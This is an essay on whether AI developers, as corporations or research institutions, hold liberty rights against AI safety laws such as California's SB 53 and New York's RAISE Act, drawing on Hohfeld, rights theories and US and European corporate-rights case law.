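# Do corporations and research institutions hold liberty rights against AI safety regulation?

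## What it means for a company to claim a liberty right

A liberty right is a protected freedom to do something, which others, especially the state, need a good reason to restrict. Examples include freedom of speech, freedom of inquiry and the freedom to carry on a trade. Philosophers mostly discuss these as freedoms of individuals, but companies and universities invoke them too, and could do so against the laws on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) that several American states have now passed. A developer might object that an order to publish its safety plans compels it to speak, that a limit on training a model restricts research, or that a ban on releasing a model stops it from carrying on a lawful business. The company xAI has already sued California on free-speech grounds over a law about training data.

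A company's claim to a liberty right has a holder, a content and a weight. If a developer objects to a law delaying the release of its newest model, the holder of the right might be the company itself, only the engineers and shareholders who act through it, or the people who want to use the model. The content might be speech, research or trade, since the release could plausibly count as any of them. The weight is how strong a reason the state needs before it may interfere.

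Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. A court might accept that companies have full speech rights and still find that releasing a model is not speech. A philosopher might deny that a company has any rights and still think that the law wrongs its engineers. Even a genuine right may give way when the state is trying to prevent mass deaths. Public argument tends to confuse these questions. The slogan that corporations are not people is relevant only to who holds the right, while evidence that a model is dangerous is relevant mainly to how much weight the right has.

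### Liberties, claims and powers

The word "right" is ambiguous. In 1913, the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld distinguished its meanings by what each implies for the other party.

In Hohfeld's scheme, a party has a liberty to do something when it owes nobody a duty not to do it. Until 1 January 2027, a large developer has a liberty to release a model in New York without first filing a disclosure statement with the state, because no New York safety statute requires one before then. A liberty alone protects very little. If two laboratories are both at liberty to hire the same researcher, the one that misses out has no complaint against the other.

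A claim is stronger because someone else owes the holder a duty. A developer has a claim against a departing engineer taking its model weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what a model produces. An engineer who takes them wrongs the company. A power is an ability to change what others may or must do. When a developer licenses its model to a hospital, it gives the hospital a liberty to run the model, and if the contract lets the developer revoke the licence, the developer can take that liberty away.

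Constitutional rights involve another of Hohfeld's terms, the immunity. One party has an immunity when another lacks the power to change its legal position. If the Constitution bars a legislature from imposing a certain duty, the person it would have bound has an immunity. A liberty right in the full sense therefore combines a liberty, usually with claims against interference, and an immunity against laws that would abolish it without adequate reason. A developer that points out that no statute used to limit what it could train shows only that it had a liberty. It would also have to show that the legislature lacked the power to end that liberty, which is the issue companies bring to court.

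### What a holder of rights must be like

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the holder of a right. On the interest theory, rights protect well-being. Joseph Raz, its best-known modern defender, held that someone has a right when an aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason to place others under a duty. A holder must then have interests of its own, meaning that things can go better or worse for it. Infants plainly have such interests, but it is less clear that companies do, since what is good for a company may just be what is good for its shareholders, staff and customers. Raz included "artificial persons" such as corporations among the possible holders through a separate clause that doesn't really explain why they belong.

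On the will theory, rights protect choice. H. L. A. Hart described a right-holder as a small-scale sovereign over another person's duty, able to insist on it, waive it or sue if that person breaches it. Holding a right therefore requires a capacity to decide, which has the awkward result that infants have no rights. Companies seem to have this capacity, since their boards settle lawsuits, waive contract terms and enforce patents. A sceptic can reply that only the directors choose and that the company's "will" is a figure of speech, so the theory helps companies only if an organisation can make decisions that are properly its own.

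Both theories can be applied to moral rights and to legal ones, but the two should be treated separately. A legal right exists because a constitution, a statute or a court recognises it, while moral rights, if there are any, exist whether or not the law recognises them. Legislatures grant legal entitlements for many practical reasons. California's safety law, for example, lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and someone could support that provision without believing that companies have moral standing. Similarly, a ruling that a corporation has freedom of speech settles what American law is, but not whether silencing the corporation wrongs it.

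Being a legal person also does not settle which rights an organisation has. Legal personality means that the law lets something own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. American cities have it, yet the Supreme Court has refused to let a city invoke the Fourteenth Amendment's protections against its own state. Statutes often treat organisations as persons only to impose duties on them. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the state's AI safety law, defines "person" to include companies, associations and any other nongovernmental organisation. This definition allows the law's duties to apply to these organisations but grants them no freedoms.

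### What the safety laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious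 injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The organisations that build frontier AI take several legal forms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's operating company is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, and Meta develops its models in-house. Both Alphabet and Meta are listed companies. Universities and nonprofits such as the Allen Institute for AI also train models,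 generally with far less computing power. The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI. SB 53 has no such exemption, so it would seem to cover a private university with enough revenue and a large enough training run.

A large developer under SB 53 must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside evaluators and secures its unreleased weights. With each new model it must publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and summaries of the risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures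 someone, to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law forbids retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

None of this sets a level of safety that a model must reach. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check what they say. But besides requiring publication, SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has written, and the state can fine it for failing to. A free speech objection fits the duty to publish much better than the duty to comply.

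Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought New York's law close to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The remaining differences mostly make New York's law stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, penalties rise to $3 million for each violation after the first, and the office in charge may consider adding reporting requirements by regulation. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November and that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit a week later.

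Safety rules differ in how they affect a developer's liberty to train and release a model. A disclosure rule leaves that liberty in place but adds a duty to tell someone about the model. A licensing rule removes the liberty and gives an official the power to restore it. A prohibition also removes it, but only a change in the law can restore it.

The RAISE Act includes a registration requirement, with a fee to pay for the state's oversight. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, and one that does so faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers matters such as the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the New York State Senate's text gives the office no stated ground for refusing it.

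California nearly adopted a stronger rule in 2024 with SB 1047. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, the bill would have required developers either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous capabilities or to take precautions against their use. This amounted to a conditional prohibition, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found in mid-November that California still had no substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release, and that the state's later laws on AI audits do not require developers to undergo one. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September on a draft bill that would let the federal government stop releases and would override state AI laws. If it passed in that form,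 the strongest AI safety rule would be federal, and companies' objections would shift from compelled speech to restrictions on their conduct.

### How strong a justification the state needs

American courts weigh a constitutional right by applying a level of scrutiny, which is how strong a justification they require for a law that restricts the right. Ordinary economic regulation gets rational basis review, under which a law stands if it is rationally related to some legitimate aim. The challenger has to rule out every such aim that might support the law, and governments nearly always win. A developer that objects to a safety rule only as a burden on its business can expect this review, so it has an obvious motive to describe the same burden as a burden on speech.

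The First Amendment protects speech, so the state has a harder time justifying laws that regulate it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that strict scrutiny is the default for laws that regulate speech by its content, including laws that order a speaker to say something specific. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

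Intermediate scrutiny, which lies between the two, requires a substantial government interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. Courts often apply it to laws that target conduct and restrict expression only incidentally. A Lawfare article argued that SB 1047 would have survived this test even if model weights or outputs had some expressive element, because preventing mass casualties is clearly a substantial interest and the state need not choose the least restrictive means.

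Courts apply two tests specific to commercial speech, which is roughly speech tied to selling something. The test for restrictions comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. If the speech is lawful and not misleading, a court asks whether the government's interest is substantial, whether the rule directly advances it, and whether the rule is more extensive than necessary. This is a form of intermediate scrutiny.

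*Zauderer* (1985) set a less demanding test for required disclosures. Ohio had disciplined a lawyer for advertising that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement to disclose this, reasoning that the Constitution protects advertising largely for the benefit of the people who read it, so an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding facts from them. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that this test applies.

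Getting a court to reach that decision has become harder. Some judges apply *Zauderer* to compelled factual disclosures generally, others treat it as an exception to *Central Hudson*, and a minority would confine it to correcting deceptive advertising. Judges also disagree about what counts as uncontroversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a warning about mobile phone radiation. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the danger.

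Much of what SB 53 requires developers to publish is plain fact, such as the languages a model supports. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are harder to classify because they report a developer's judgment about a danger on which experts differ. The Ninth Circuit has applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. California could answer that the children's law drew businesses into judging which content was harmful, whereas SB 53 requires a developer to describe, in its own terms, tests of its own product.

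## Which rights courts have given companies, and on what grounds

American courts have considered companies' constitutional rights one at a time, as companies invoked them against a tax, a subpoena or a spending ban, and have never ruled on whether companies hold such rights in general. Their reasoning is often inconsistent from case to case. Some opinions treat a corporation as a creation of the state, with only the rights the state chose to give it. Others focus on the shareholders behind it, and a few treat it as a real entity in its own right. In *Reconceiving Corporate Personhood*, Pollman (2010) found that the cases share the idea that a corporation can hold rights in order to protect the people behind it. She adds that this idea alone is not enough to determine which rights a court should grant.

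### Railroads and property

California's 1879 constitution let property owners deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property, but it denied this deduction to railroads that ran through more than one county. The Southern Pacific, which owed more than $30 million on a mortgage, did not pay its 1882 tax, and Santa Clara County sued for $13,366.53. The company argued that the state had denied it the equal protection of the laws, which the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees to any "person".

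According to the official report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* (1886), Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced before argument that the justices did not want to hear whether the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause applied to corporations, because they all thought it did. Justice John Marshall Harlan's opinion did not decide that question. It held the whole tax assessment invalid under California law because state assessors had included the railroad's fences, which only county officials could assess, and nobody could work out how much of the tax came from them. Pollman recounts that the court reporter later checked the wording of the remark with Waite, who let him decide whether to print it, since the Court had "avoided meeting the constitutional question". The reporter put the point at the head of the published case, and later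 judges cited it as a holding.

Justice Stephen Field, hearing tax cases in California in 1882, argued that taking a corporation's property in effect takes its shareholders' property, because their shares lose value. The Supreme Court adopted a similar view in *Pembina* (1888), where it called corporations associations of individuals, and a year later it extended their protection to include due process. But in *Pembina* it also refused to count corporations among the "citizens" whose privileges the Constitution protects, because they are artificial persons with only the attributes a legislature gives them. The Court had given a better reason for this refusal in *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), which was that shareholders who claimed a citizen's privileges through their company would also have to accept a citizen's full liability for its debts.

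Field's argument works well for property, since a discriminatory tax on a railroad does make its shareholders poorer. It is less clear what shareholders lose when the state stops their company from publishing something they remain free to publish themselves. Pollman (2021), in *Corporate Personhood and Limited Sovereignty*, argues that the nineteenth-century Court roughly followed this distinction between property and liberty. It protected the contracts, property and access to courts that a separate legal entity needs to do business, but rejected liberty rights for business corporations.

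### Company papers and self-incrimination

In 1905 a federal grand jury investigating the tobacco trade under antitrust law summoned Mr Hale, secretary and treasurer of the MacAndrews & Forbes Company. It ordered him to bring the company's agreements and correspondence with six other firms, and every letter the company had received from thirteen more since its founding. A statute protected Hale from prosecution over what he disclosed, but he refused to answer questions or hand over any documents, and a judge jailed him for contempt.

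In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a corporation has no Fifth Amendment privilege against incriminating itself. It reasoned that a legislature that creates a corporation keeps the right to inspect its books and find out whether it has exceeded its powers. But the Court also held that the Fourth Amendment protects corporations from unreasonable searches, because a corporation is an association of individuals who keep the constitutional protections appropriate to such a body when they organise. The Court found the demand for practically all of the company's papers unreasonable, but Hale still lost because he had refused to produce any.

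In a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hale v. Henkel*, Justice David Brewer objected that if "person" includes corporations in the Fourteenth Amendment, it must include them in the Fifth. He was right about the wording. The Fifth Amendment uses "person" for both the privilege against self-incrimination and due process, and the Court had already applied the amendment's due process clause to a railroad company in 1893. The text therefore cannot be the reason companies have due process protection but not the privilege.

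Companies still have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court added that an officer cannot withhold company records even when they incriminate the officer, though the officer may decline to testify. An AI developer therefore could not refuse to file a safety incident report under SB 53 on the ground that the report might expose the company to a penalty.

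### The end of freedom of contract

A company's most natural objection to regulation is that it has a right to run its business, and American courts took that objection seriously for about three decades. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with the freedom of employers and employees to make contracts, which the Court held was part of the liberty guaranteed by the Fourteenth Amendment. Lochner was an individual bakery owner, but Mayer (1990), in *Personalizing the Impersonal*, explains that the ruling gave corporations a powerful way to challenge regulation once they counted as persons under the same Amendment. By the mid-1930s the Court had struck down about 200 economic regulations, many at the request of companies. Most of these regulations concerned labour, prices or entry into a trade.

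In *Northwestern National Life Insurance v. Riggs* (1906), the Court still confined the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment to natural persons. Companies instead argued that regulations deprived them of property, which the Amendment also protects, so this limit made little practical difference.

The Supreme Court abandoned its freedom-of-contract doctrine in 1937 in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, where a hotel company challenged Washington State's minimum wage for women. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Constitution does not mention freedom of contract and that the liberty it protects is subject to reasonable regulation in the community's interest. A year later, in *Carolene Products*, the Court said it would presume that ordinary commercial laws had a rational basis, while suggesting in a footnote that laws restricting specific rights such as speech might deserve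 closer examination. Defenders of this double standard usually argue that a business that loses a political fight over wages or prices can try again at the next election, whereas censorship damages the political process people need to change any law.

Since then the Supreme Court has not struck down an economic regulation for violating freedom of contract. Lower courts occasionally find one irrational. In 2013 a federal appeals court sided with a Louisiana abbey whose monks were forbidden by the state to sell coffins without a funeral director's licence, because the rule's only apparent purpose was to shield funeral homes from competition. A statute meant to prevent mass deaths clearly has a purpose other than shielding businesses from competition. According to Mayer, once freedom-of-contract claims stopped succeeding, companies moved their challenges from the Fourteenth Amendment to the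 Bill of Rights, above all to freedom of speech.

### Speech before *Citizens United*

The change began when consumers challenged Virginia's ban on pharmacists advertising prescription drug prices. In *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down the ban and gave commercial speech constitutional protection for the first time. Coates (2015), in *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment*, points out that because no pharmacy was asking to speak, the Court relied on customers' interest in receiving the information.

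The Court applied similar reasoning to political speech in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Massachusetts barred business corporations from spending money to influence referendums that did not materially affect their property, business or assets. The bank and four other companies wanted to campaign against a graduated personal income tax. The Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the Court should ask whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment exists to protect, rather than whether corporations have First Amendment rights. Debate on a ballot measure is such speech, and in his view its value in informing voters did not depend on who paid for it.

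Coates reads this as a simple argument that corporations have rights because they are legally people and people have rights. Powell did rely on the earlier personhood cases to apply the First Amendment against a state, but his main argument does not depend on who holds the right. It would protect the bank's advertisements for the voters' sake even if silencing the bank did not wrong the bank. Justice Byron White dissented, partly because he thought speech made for profit expressed nobody's convictions. Powell also limited the ruling to ballot measures and noted that Congress might be able to show a danger of corruption when companies spend money on candidate elections.

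*Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990) tested that reservation. The Chamber, a nonprofit corporation whose members were mostly businesses, wanted to buy a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate for the state legislature. Michigan law required corporations to pay for such advertisements from separate political funds, not their general funds. The Supreme Court upheld the law six to three. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that state-granted advantages such as limited liability help corporations build up wealth that has little to do with public support for their political views, and that this wealth can distort elections. He accepted that the Chamber had a free speech right covering the advertisement and applied strict scrutiny, but he found Michigan's reason strong enough to justify limiting that right.

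Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, addressed the complaint that managers spend shareholders' money on causes the shareholders may oppose. According to *Business as Usual* (Mitchell, 2021), he answered "That is the deal" and said that shareholders who dislike it can vote the managers out or sell their shares.

### *Citizens United*

Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Austin* in *Citizens United* (2010). In January 2008, the nonprofit corporation Citizens United released a documentary attacking Hillary Clinton, who was seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. It wanted to offer the film free to cable subscribers, but federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds for broadcasts about a candidate within 30 days of a primary. They could instead set up a political action committee, a separate body that raises its own money from people connected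 with the organisation.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, first rejected the argument that the committees made the restriction acceptable. A committee is a separate association and is expensive to run, so its freedom to speak does not allow the corporation to speak. He then argued, on two grounds, that government may not restrict political speech because of who the speaker is. He said that Congress may not punish "associations of citizens" for political speech (quoted in the Campaign Legal Center's *Citizens United v. FEC*), which treats the right as one that members exercise together. He also relied on *Bellotti*'s point that voters lose information when the state silences any source of it.

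Kennedy then rejected the three interests the government offered in defence of the ban. On corporate wealth, the concern in *Austin*, he answered that all speakers, including newspapers and rich individuals, use money they gained in the marketplace, and that the same reasoning would let Congress silence media companies. He also denied that the state may demand silence in return for the advantages of the corporate form. He counted only the exchange of money for political favours as corruption, and held that spending outside a candidate's control does not give rise to such an exchange. He thought shareholders who disagree with the company's message could correct abuses through their votes. Kennedy's opening, as printed in Open Casebook's *Campaign Finance, Unions, and Corporate Speech Issues*, describes *Austin* as permitting a ban based on the speaker's corporate identity. That description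 leaves out Marshall's reason, which concerned the wealth that the corporate form lets a speaker accumulate.

Scalia wrote separately to argue from the Constitution's original meaning. He said the First Amendment's text protects speech and gives no basis for excluding any type of speaker. He also said the founding generation knew corporations well, and that any resentment of them came from the monopolies many held. He cited political statements from the period by a religious corporation and two advocacy groups. Pollman notes that he gave no early example of political spending by a business corporation. Coates adds that early charters limited business corporations to stated purposes, and that individuals, not corporations, owned the newspapers of the time.

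Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting for four justices, objected to treating corporations exactly like people, though he did not claim that they have no speech rights. He pointed out that the law already restricts speech based on who is speaking, as when it limits what soldiers, prisoners, civil servants and foreigners may say. He added that corporations cannot vote or hold office, that foreigners may control them, and that their interests may conflict with those of voters. On his reading, the founders took it for granted that legislatures could regulate corporations comprehensively for the public good. He also thought it hard to say whose views a company expresses when its managers buy political advertisements, since customers, employees and most shareholders have no say in the decision. Stevens had the stronger historical argument about business corporations, but the history settles less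 than either side wanted, because eighteenth-century Americans did not think of advertising or campaign spending in modern terms.

In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court left in place the federal ban on corporate contributions to candidates, declined to decide whether Congress could bar foreign-controlled companies from election spending, and did not change the lower protection for commercial speech. The National Constitution Center's *Citizens United v. FEC* therefore overstates the decision when it describes it as giving corporations the same speech rights as natural persons.

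Kennedy's argument concerned political speech and did not address most business regulation, such as product standards, licences or accident reports. Eight justices also upheld requirements that Citizens United identify itself in its advertisements and report its spending, and Kennedy treated disclosure as a milder alternative to a ban. In 2021, however, the Court struck down California's demand that charities report their major donors to the state, using a stricter version of the test it had applied to Citizens United's disclosures. That ruling rested on the donors' freedom of association, which is not obviously at stake when a company reports the results of its own safety tests.

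### Religion, and the rights companies lack

The Green family owned and managed Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with more than 13,000 employees. Federal rules under the Affordable Care Act required employers' health plans to cover contraceptives, and the family objected to four of the methods on religious grounds. The family sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which forbids the federal government to substantially burden a person's religious exercise unless it uses the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

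In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the company. As Mitchell recounts, Justice Samuel Alito held that the owners had not forfeited the statute's protection by choosing to incorporate. A general federal definition of "person" includes corporations, and Alito said that companies are given rights to protect the people associated with them. He assumed that access to contraceptives was a compelling interest, but found that the government had a less restrictive way to provide them because it already had an arrangement for religious nonprofits. He limited the ruling to closely held companies. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied that his logic would extend to companies of any size, including publicly traded ones.

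Alito's argument is most convincing where a family owns and runs the business. It would be much harder to say whose religion a listed company was exercising. *Hobby Lobby* also rests on a statute that Congress could amend. That statute binds only the federal government, so it offers no defence against the safety laws of California or New York.

According to Mayer, as late as 1960 a corporation arguably had only the Fifth Amendment's due process protection from the Bill of Rights. By 1990 it could also invoke protections against unreasonable regulatory searches and against a second trial for the same offence, rights to a jury, and several speech rights, including a right not to carry other people's messages. Companies still cannot vote, and they have neither the privilege against self-incrimination nor the constitutional privileges of citizens. The Supreme Court said in 1950 that they cannot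 claim the same right to privacy as individuals, and in 2011 it held that AT&T had no "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act.

Powell explained the pattern in a footnote in *Bellotti* by saying that some guarantees are "purely personal", depending on their nature, history and purpose. This fits voting, but it does not explain why a chain of shops can claim religious exercise, which seems at least as personal as a refusal to testify. The needs of regulators better explain why courts refused companies certain rights in older cases. In *Hale*, the Court worried that a state unable to inspect company records could not tell whether companies obeyed the law. When it upheld the criminal liability of corporations in 1909, it reasoned that immunity would remove the only effective means of controlling them. Pollman concludes that the modern doctrine has no limiting principle. *Hobby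 Lobby* supports her conclusion, because once a court treats a company as an association of people, it could extend almost any of those people's rights to the company.

### Who wins First Amendment cases

To measure how much companies had gained, Coates identified 423 cases on speech, press or assembly in a database of Supreme Court decisions since 1946. He sorted the parties into businesses, individuals and others, then compared the years before and after *Virginia Pharmacy*.

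Before that decision, businesses took part in 26 percent of the cases, about 1.5 a year. Afterwards they took part in 34 percent, about 2.2 a year. Cases involving individuals fell from 4.3 to 3.6 a year. The success rate of businesses rose from 20 percent to 55 percent, the same as that of individuals, whose rate had been 41 percent. Before 1976, every company that persuaded the Court to strike down a law on First Amendment grounds sold expression itself, as film distributors and newspapers do. Later winners included drug sellers and electric utilities, which used speech to sell something else.

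Because the Supreme Court chooses its own cases, Coates also looked at the federal appeals courts, which mostly can't choose theirs. He found 414 decisions citing *Central Hudson*, the 1980 commercial speech case, including 50 in the first five years and 79 between 2010 and 2014. Citations of landmark rulings on illegal searches and abortion, by contrast, fell over time. Businesses were parties in ten of the 2014 decisions citing *Central Hudson* and won five.

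These figures support a narrower claim than the one in Coates's abstract, that nearly half of First Amendment challenges now benefit businesses. In his Supreme Court data, the share since the late 1980s is between 35 and 40 percent. Coates acknowledges that the win rates are hard to interpret, because litigants tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, which pushes results towards an even split. He also counts a newspaper sued for libel as a business and puts public-interest organisations among the "others", so his categories do not cleanly separate corporate from human speakers. The party in court may not be the only one who benefits, either, since shoppers also gained from drug price advertising. The data do establish that ordinary companies began winning speech cases only after 1976 and have kept bringing them. *The Disembodied First Amendment* (2023) lists robocalls, tobacco warnings,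 product labels and business licensing among the subjects of their more recent challenges.

### The European tests

American judges decided case by case which rights companies have, whereas Germany's constitution contains a general rule. Article 19(3) of the Basic Law extends basic rights to domestic legal persons so far as the nature of each right permits. Property and the freedom to pursue an occupation qualify, and freedom of research can, but human dignity does not. The Federal Constitutional Court has traditionally asked whether an organisation's formation and activity express the free development of the people behind it, which resembles the American idea of an association of individuals. In 1997 the court denied companies the privilege against self-incrimination, the same result as in *Hale* but for a different reason, namely that the privilege rests on human dignity, which companies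 do not have.

German courts also protect the occupational freedom of large companies less strongly than that of small ones. In 1979 the Constitutional Court upheld a law giving employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers. It reasoned that running a small firm can be part of how a person shapes their life, while the freedom of a very large enterprise has little of this personal character and affects many people outside it. On that view, a frontier AI developer would have occupational freedom, but with weaker protection than a software company with three employees.

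Article 19(3) is also limited to "domestic" companies. The Court extended it to companies from other EU countries in 2011, but an American company generally cannot invoke Germany's substantive basic rights in its own name.

The Court's 2016 judgment on nuclear power is the closest German parallel to a catastrophic-risk rule. After the Fukushima accident, parliament set fixed dates for closing all nuclear plants, and three energy companies complained that this violated their property rights. The Court accepted that the companies had such rights, including, as an exception, Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns. It still upheld the closures, ruling that parliament could respond to the accident without new evidence that German reactors were dangerous. The companies' rights did win them compensation for certain investments and unused production allowances, which shifted part of the policy's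 cost.

Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices", a kind of protection that American constitutional law has abandoned. In the leading case, *Sky Österreich* (2013), Sky had paid millions of euros for exclusive rights to broadcast Europa League football in Austria. An EU directive required it to let other broadcasters show short news extracts and to charge them no more than the extra cost of providing access, which in this case was nothing. The EU Court of Justice agreed that the rule interfered with Sky's freedom to conduct a business, including its freedom to set a price. It upheld the rule because the extracts served the public's interest in information and were limited to 90 seconds in general news programmes. The Court said that the cautious wording of Article 16 allows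 public authorities to intervene in economic activity in a broad range of ways.

This protection is weak, but it is stronger than rational basis review because a court examines whether the interference is proportionate. In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), the same Court rejected a Greek rule that let officials block mass redundancies on vague criteria such as the state of the labour market. A European licensing scheme for AI models could be open to the same objection if it let officials refuse a licence without saying when they may do so. EU law protects companies against self-incrimination more than American law does. Under *Orkem* (1989), a company must give competition investigators documents and facts, but the investigators cannot force it to give answers that admit an infringement.

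The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 states, lets any "person, non-governmental organisation or group of individuals" bring a complaint, and companies do so regularly. Its property clause expressly covers legal persons. In *Autronic* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights held that freedom of expression protects companies too, after Switzerland had stopped an electronics firm from receiving Soviet television by satellite for a demonstration at a trade fair. In *Colas Est* (2002), the Court extended the right to respect for the "home" to the offices of French road builders, which inspectors had searched without a judge's permission, though it accepted that the state might interfere more freely with business premises than with a dwelling. Unlike the US Supreme Court in *Hobby Lobby*, the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, held in 1979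 that a profit-making corporation could not rely on freedom of religion, in a case brought by a Swiss company objecting to church tax.

The European Convention on Human Rights contains no freedom to conduct a business, so a developer challenging a safety rule at the European Court of Human Rights would have to rely on the right to property or freedom of expression. It could easily show that it can hold either right. But Article 10, which protects expression, allows restrictions for public safety, and since *Markt Intern* (1989) the Court has given governments wide discretion over commercial speech. The main question would be whether the rule was proportionate to the danger.

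## Rights derived from a company's members and audience

A company can win a constitutional case without having any rights of its own if the court treats it as representing people who do. The Supreme Court reasoned this way as early as 1809, in a suit by the first Bank of the United States against two citizens of Georgia. Federal courts could hear the dispute only if it was between citizens of different states. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation is "certainly not a citizen", but he accepted the case because the bank's members were all citizens of Pennsylvania.

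An AI developer might prefer to claim rights derived from its members or audience, because it would not have to show that it is a group agent (an organisation with judgments of its own) or that things can go well or badly for it. It would still have to show a connection between the company and particular people, and how close that connection must be is disputed.

### The company as its members

According to the aggregate theory, a company is the people in it, acting under a common name. *Corporations: Rights and Obligations*, a summary of a 1979 article in the *Georgia Law Review*, presents a strong version in which owners keep their rights when they exercise them together. A corporation therefore has "all and only" the rights that its owners already held, could exercise through such a body, and chose in its founding documents to exercise through it. The article concludes that corporations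 have most of individuals' general rights of speech and action.

A company differs from its members in important ways. The company, not its members, owns its buildings, and it would keep the same debts if they all left. Macey and Strine (2019), in *Citizens United as Bad Corporate Law*, call the description of corporations as "associations of citizens" an erroneous theory. *Neither Persons nor Associations* (2022) argues that a corporation is a property-owning legal entity entirely distinct from its members, so their rights do not pass to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* also discusses the problem that, if a right belongs to the set of current members, its holder changes whenever someone joins or leaves. The entry answers that this makes little practical difference while the members' interests stay much the same. That seems fair for a village or a choir, but less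 so for a company whose shares trade all day.

### Derivative and instrumental rights

In *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights*, Blair and Pollman (2015) tie a corporation's rights to people without equating the corporation with those people. They read two centuries of cases as showing that the Supreme Court has granted corporations constitutional rights only to protect people, never in their own right. Derivative rights protect people whom the corporation represents, and instrumental rights protect people outside it, such as voters who want information.

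They argue that a court should recognise a derivative right only if it can identify a specific group of natural persons who joined together for purposes related to that right. The nonprofit Citizens United meets this test because a finite group of people formed it to engage in political advocacy. Coca-Cola has hundreds of thousands of shareholders, many of them other corporations, who did not come together to express political opinions, so it does not meet the test.

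Blair and Pollman consider an instrumental right weaker because it is further removed from anyone who holds the right originally. A law that protects a company's speech for the sake of listeners may also regulate that speech for their sake. Their example is a group called "Littleton Neighbors Voting No", which spent $170,000 in Colorado to defeat a zoning restriction that would have kept out a Wal-Mart. The group's only funder turned out to be Wal-Mart, and voters could hardly judge the group's message without knowing that.

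Joo (2015), in *Corporate Speech & the Rights of Others*, agrees that the cases rest on other people's rights, and infers that a constitutional amendment declaring corporations not to be "persons" would barely change the law of corporate speech. Joo objects that the Court assumes a company's acts reflect the will of the people behind it, whereas corporate law deliberately concentrates control in professional managers.

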